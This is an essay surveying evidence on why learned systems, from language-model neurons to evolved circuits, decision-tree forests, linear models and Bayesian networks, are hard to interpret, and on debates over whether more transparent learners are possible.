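Even if every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had a short, correct description, reading all 458,752 at one minute each would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards. AI agents can do much of the reading, but someone still has to decide what to ask them.

The connections between neurons are a bigger problem. Llama has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and any of these pairs might interact. Most don't matter for a given input, but many do. In the grammar task, where about 200 neurons were enough, Arora and colleagues tried removing connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. They had to keep around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt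 of tens of words, even with a second network to simplify them.

Knowledge is also spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for related concepts, so a reader can see what each contributes, but removing the fact means finding enough of them. In their second study, most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous information seemed to hide it instead.

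It is also unclear whether descriptions of neurons stay accurate on unusual inputs. Researchers write them from passages of ordinary text that activate the neuron. testingthewaters points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which those passages may not cover. No one outside the leading laboratories knows whether these results apply to their unpublished architectures.

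These results cannot show whether gradient descent is to blame, because every model in the comparison was trained with it. The large connection counts might come from the learning rule or from the amount of information a language model has to store. The results do weaken the claim that gradient descent alone makes neurons unreadable, because neurons in the 2026 models are easier to read than those in the 2023 models, even though both were trained with the same learning rule.

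Arora and colleagues suspect that newer architectures help, including mixture-of-experts models and gated neurons, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through. Better tools and larger models could also explain the improvement. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the 2026 tests on the one-layer model from 2023, then on a version of it with gated neurons.

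## Learned models that are not neural networks

The language models in the previous section are all neural networks trained by gradient descent. Other systems that learn from examples have no neurons, and many never calculate a gradient. If these systems are just as hard to interpret as neural networks once they perform as well, neither the network nor the learning rule is likely to be the main cause.

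### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections could be set by software. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to specify. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock. Each cell reacted in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone took 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat.

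Each generation had 50 circuits, and the computer tested every one on the real chip. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked cells at random, held their outputs constant and kept every change that did no harm. This left 32 cells whose outputs could not be held constant without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that they fine-tune the timing of signals passing nearby, but did not show how the circuit measures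 the length of a pulse.

The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon where it evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7% and took 100 more generations to recover.

A learned system can therefore be hard to explain even if it has only 32 working parts, does a simple task and was trained without gradient descent. Thompson argues that engineers keep circuits understandable by dividing them into parts and limiting how the parts interact, at every level, while evolution had no such limits and selected only for the right output. But this is a single circuit, and an extreme case, because its diagram leaves out some of what it does. A neural network's weights and architecture leave nothing out in this way, since they fully determine what it computes.

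### Useless code in evolved programs

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually trees of operations. The programs tend to grow far larger than the task requires, which researchers call bloat. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for a task with six on-off inputs, where two select which of the other four to copy to the output. Programs grew to a million nodes (operations and inputs), which was the limit in most runs, and to more than 100 million in the longest.

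Almost none of this code has any effect. For example, "x and not x" is always 0, so joining it to other code with "and" also gives 0, however that other code grows or changes. In a typical run, an average of only 497 nodes made any difference. Even this working part was longer than necessary, since 25 nodes can do the task with the same four operations.

Bloat probably arises because useless code protects a program from harmful changes. The algorithm makes each child by replacing part of one program with part of another. This can break working code, but it does no harm if the replacement is in code that has no effect. In one run, during the 500 generations after every program first had a perfect score, 99.6% of the children were changed only in code beneath a part with a constant output. Selection for surviving random changes may have helped make the Picbreeder skull orderly, but here it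 mostly favoured useless code.

Software can remove much of the padding. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) searched each program for pieces that gave the same outputs on all the training data, such as 3x and x + x + x, and replaced the larger with the smaller. This made programs two to three times smaller on average across five prediction tasks. Allowing small differences in output made them 10 to 20 times smaller, but the best programs became less accurate. They argue that the simplified programs are much easier to interpret, which is plausible, though they didn't test this with readers.

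Evolved programs can look harder to interpret than they are, because some of their code is useless and a reader can delete it without changing what the program does. A polysemantic neuron can't be removed this way, because the network uses it to represent each of its features.

### From one decision tree to a hundred

A decision tree is a series of questions about an input, where each answer leads to another question or to a "leaf" that gives the prediction. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, and one of its questions was whether the case came from District N. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was dragging its feet.

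Breiman also developed random forests, which train many trees with some randomness and combine their predictions by vote. He gave forests of 100 trees an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In letter recognition, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4% and a forest 3.4%. On diabetes data, the rates were 25.3% and 24.2%. The grades are his opinion, but the error rates show that the single tree, the more readable model, was sometimes much less accurate.

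A majority vote among simple decision trees can be complicated to express as a single tree. Suppose 11 trees each contain a different yes-or-no question, and the majority answer is the output. Together they have 22 leaves. A single tree that always gives the same output as the vote can't reach a leaf until six answers match. There are 462 ways to choose six "yes" answers from 11 and 462 ways to choose six "no" answers, and each needs its own leaf, so the single tree has at least 924 leaves.

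Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, measured this effect on real data. They trained forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, and calculated the smallest single tree that always gave the same answer as the forest. On a breast-cancer dataset, each forest had about 61 leaves in total, while the equivalent single tree needed 890.

Most of that complexity was unnecessary. Some branches covered combinations of inputs that never appeared in the training data and might even be impossible, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and Schiffer pruned these branches from a version of the single tree that minimised depth, which reduced it from about 2,279 leaves to 36 and lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.6%. A short explanation of a forest can therefore be good enough for familiar inputs but wrong for unusual ones, much like descriptions of a language model's neurons.

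There is also a theoretical reason why combining models makes them harder to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, count a model as interpretable if a computer can find explanations of its decisions efficiently. One kind of explanation is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

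3a + 2b + c ≥ 3

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. For an applicant with all three equal to 1, a alone settles the answer. In any linear model, one can find the smallest set by taking the inputs in order of how much each could change the total. If two linear models vote, an input may matter a great deal to one and very little to the other, so there is no single order to follow. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes intractable in the worst case. Several other kinds of explanation stay tractable for a small number of decision trees, but not for two linear models.

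These results show that a system built from simple, familiar parts can still be hard to explain. They are worst-case results, like the theorems about circuits in neural networks, and they don't measure how well a person understands a model.

### Linear models with millions of inputs

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which makes its calculation very easy to follow. But Lipton argues that to match neural networks, linear models often need people to first transform the data into many engineered inputs. Each weight then applies to an input that may have no obvious meaning.

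In one of Breiman's examples, a support vector machine read handwritten digits from images of 16 by 16 pixels. It drew a linear boundary between the digits after adding products of up to four pixels as extra inputs, which made about 186 million inputs in total. Its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed specially for these images and 6.2% for a random forest. Although the model was linear, nobody could learn much by reading its weights.

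Even a weight on a familiar input can be misleading. Lipton notes that vaccination can seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on the model's other inputs. Suppose vaccination halves the risk, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. If 80% of vaccinated people are old and 80% of unvaccinated people are young, the average risk is 8.4% with the vaccine and 7.2% without it. A linear model without age as an input will give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk of flu.

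### The argument over inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, says neural networks are hard to understand because of the "giant inscrutable matrices" inside them. This implies that some other kind of AI would be easier to understand, but it isn't clear which. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) pictures an elegant, carefully commented program but admits to not knowing what Yudkowsky had in mind.

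Bayesian networks are often proposed as an interpretable alternative to neural networks. They represent the world as variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that they look readable mainly because people label the variables.

In Wentworth's example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Suppose the sprinkler runs on 50% of summer days and it rains on 10% of them, independently. The probability that the sidewalk is wet is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If we see that it is wet, the probability of rain rises from 10% to 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 10%.

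Without the labels, X₁ affects X₂ and X₃, either of which can switch on X₄, and X₄ affects X₅. Learning that X₄ is on raises the probability of X₃ from 10% to 18%, and then learning that X₂ is on lowers it again. The calculation is the same, but a reader can't tell from it that X₃ is rain. The same network could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If a computer had learned the network from data, someone would have to work out what each variable stood for, as researchers do with neurons.

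In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader argues that learning is what makes deep learning hard to interpret, since a person could also design a neural network by hand and give every neuron a clear meaning. This is a thought experiment, but it is convincing on its main point. It also shows a flaw in the usual comparison between a hand-built Bayesian network and a trained neural network.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Wentworth's argument but thinks the title is too strong. He finds it plausible that a Bayesian network would need fewer parameters than a neural network for the same task, though he gives no measurements. If it needs five and the neural network needs 5,000, it is clearly easier to interpret, but if it needs a trillion and the neural network needs a quadrillion, people will understand neither.

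Even without labels, the arrows show, for example, that X₁ affects X₅ only through X₄. Another comment on the post points out that researchers would celebrate if they found a neural network reasoning with a large Bayesian network inside it, even if they couldn't yet say what the variables meant. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network from the start already knows that their model reasons this way.

A researcher who works on probabilistic programming makes a stronger case for structured models in the same discussion. Most systems of this kind search only among models that people have designed to be meaningful. One well-known system learns handwritten characters as short programs made of pen strokes, so whatever it learns describes strokes. This is evidence that a learned model can keep its meaning, at least in a narrow domain. Byrnes doubts that the approach would still work for a model of the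 whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. The researcher also mentions large models that people can understand, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's image renderer, but people wrote those by hand.

### How much the domain explains

Defenders of neural networks reply that the difficulty comes from the domain. They argue that any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret, because it would have to represent most of what people write about. Nobody has built a model without neurons that predicts text that well, so this prediction is untested. Some defenders add that intelligent animals evolved by growing larger brains, which suggests that intelligence needs huge numbers of simple connected units. That is an argument from analogy, and evolution may have favoured such brains simply because small mutations can improve them gradually.

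The complexity of the domain can't be the whole explanation. The two skull networks drew the same picture, but only one was orderly. The sparse transformers also had much smaller circuits than equally accurate dense ones. A complicated domain probably sets a minimum amount of work for anyone trying to understand the model, and the model's structure can add a great deal more.

Proving that a readable model exists also does not provide a procedure for learning it. Every ReLU network, for instance, has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but the tree could be enormous, and the usual methods for training trees might never find it.

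### Would a transparent learner stay transparent?

Wyeth expects that even a short, elegant learning algorithm would end up looking like noise. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation", but some of its reasons are mathematical.

The most relevant result is Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The theorem by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, limits how short a powerful predictor can be. Such a predictor could still be well organised, just as an encyclopedia is long but easy to use.

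Wyeth also points out that a fully compressed file looks random, and suggests that deep knowledge may look the same from outside. But up to a point, compression makes things clearer. "Write 01 five hundred times" is shorter and easier to understand than the 1,000 digits it produces. Trained networks also seem to be far from fully compressed, since pruning removed most of one skull network's weights and made it more orderly. The analogy therefore fits current networks poorly.

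Another of Wyeth's reasons is Blum's speedup theorem, which says that some problems have no fastest program, because another program can always do much better. Wyeth takes this as a sign that programs become more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. A reply to the essay explains that the proof uses a specially constructed problem, in which each faster program replaces a long calculation with a stored table of answers. It is unclear what the theorem implies about learning from ordinary data.

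### Restricting how a model is built

In a 2025 debate over whether inscrutable AI was always inevitable, Byrnes responded to Wyeth by asking whether the source code of an understandable AI would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would be hopelessly long and complicated, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, as GPT-3's was, and still produce a model that is hard to understand.

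One answer is that a better algorithm could store what it learns in a known format. It might produce a billion concepts, but people would know what a concept looks like in the system and how the system uses it. Decision trees already work this way, since every part is either a question or an answer. A known format makes the individual parts easy to read, but it doesn't make the whole computation easy to follow. Breiman could explain a single tree to a room of judges, but he called understanding a forest of 100 trees, which uses the same format, "a Herculean task".

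A related argument comes from computer security. Programmers can often prove that software is safe if they write it for that purpose in a suitable language, but proving even simple properties of an arbitrary program can be extremely hard. For example, one line of code can repeatedly halve a number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add one, yet mathematicians tried for decades without settling whether every starting number eventually reaches 1. By analogy, it would be better to restrict how an AI develops than to train it freely and inspect it afterwards.

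Some direct evidence supports this approach. Thompson's circuit shows what a search can produce when only the hardware restricts it. The sparse transformers show that strictly limiting connections can make a learned model easier to trace, though this takes a lot of computation.

Some people propose building an AI from separate modules with narrow connections between them, so that someone studying the AI would at least know where to look for a given function. They often compare this to the brain, where each region has broadly the same job in everyone. The analogy is limited, because many neurons within a region still respond to mixtures of features. Experiments in which networks evolved to be modular when connections were penalized are better evidence that such wiring is achievable, but they didn't test whether people found the networks easier to understand.
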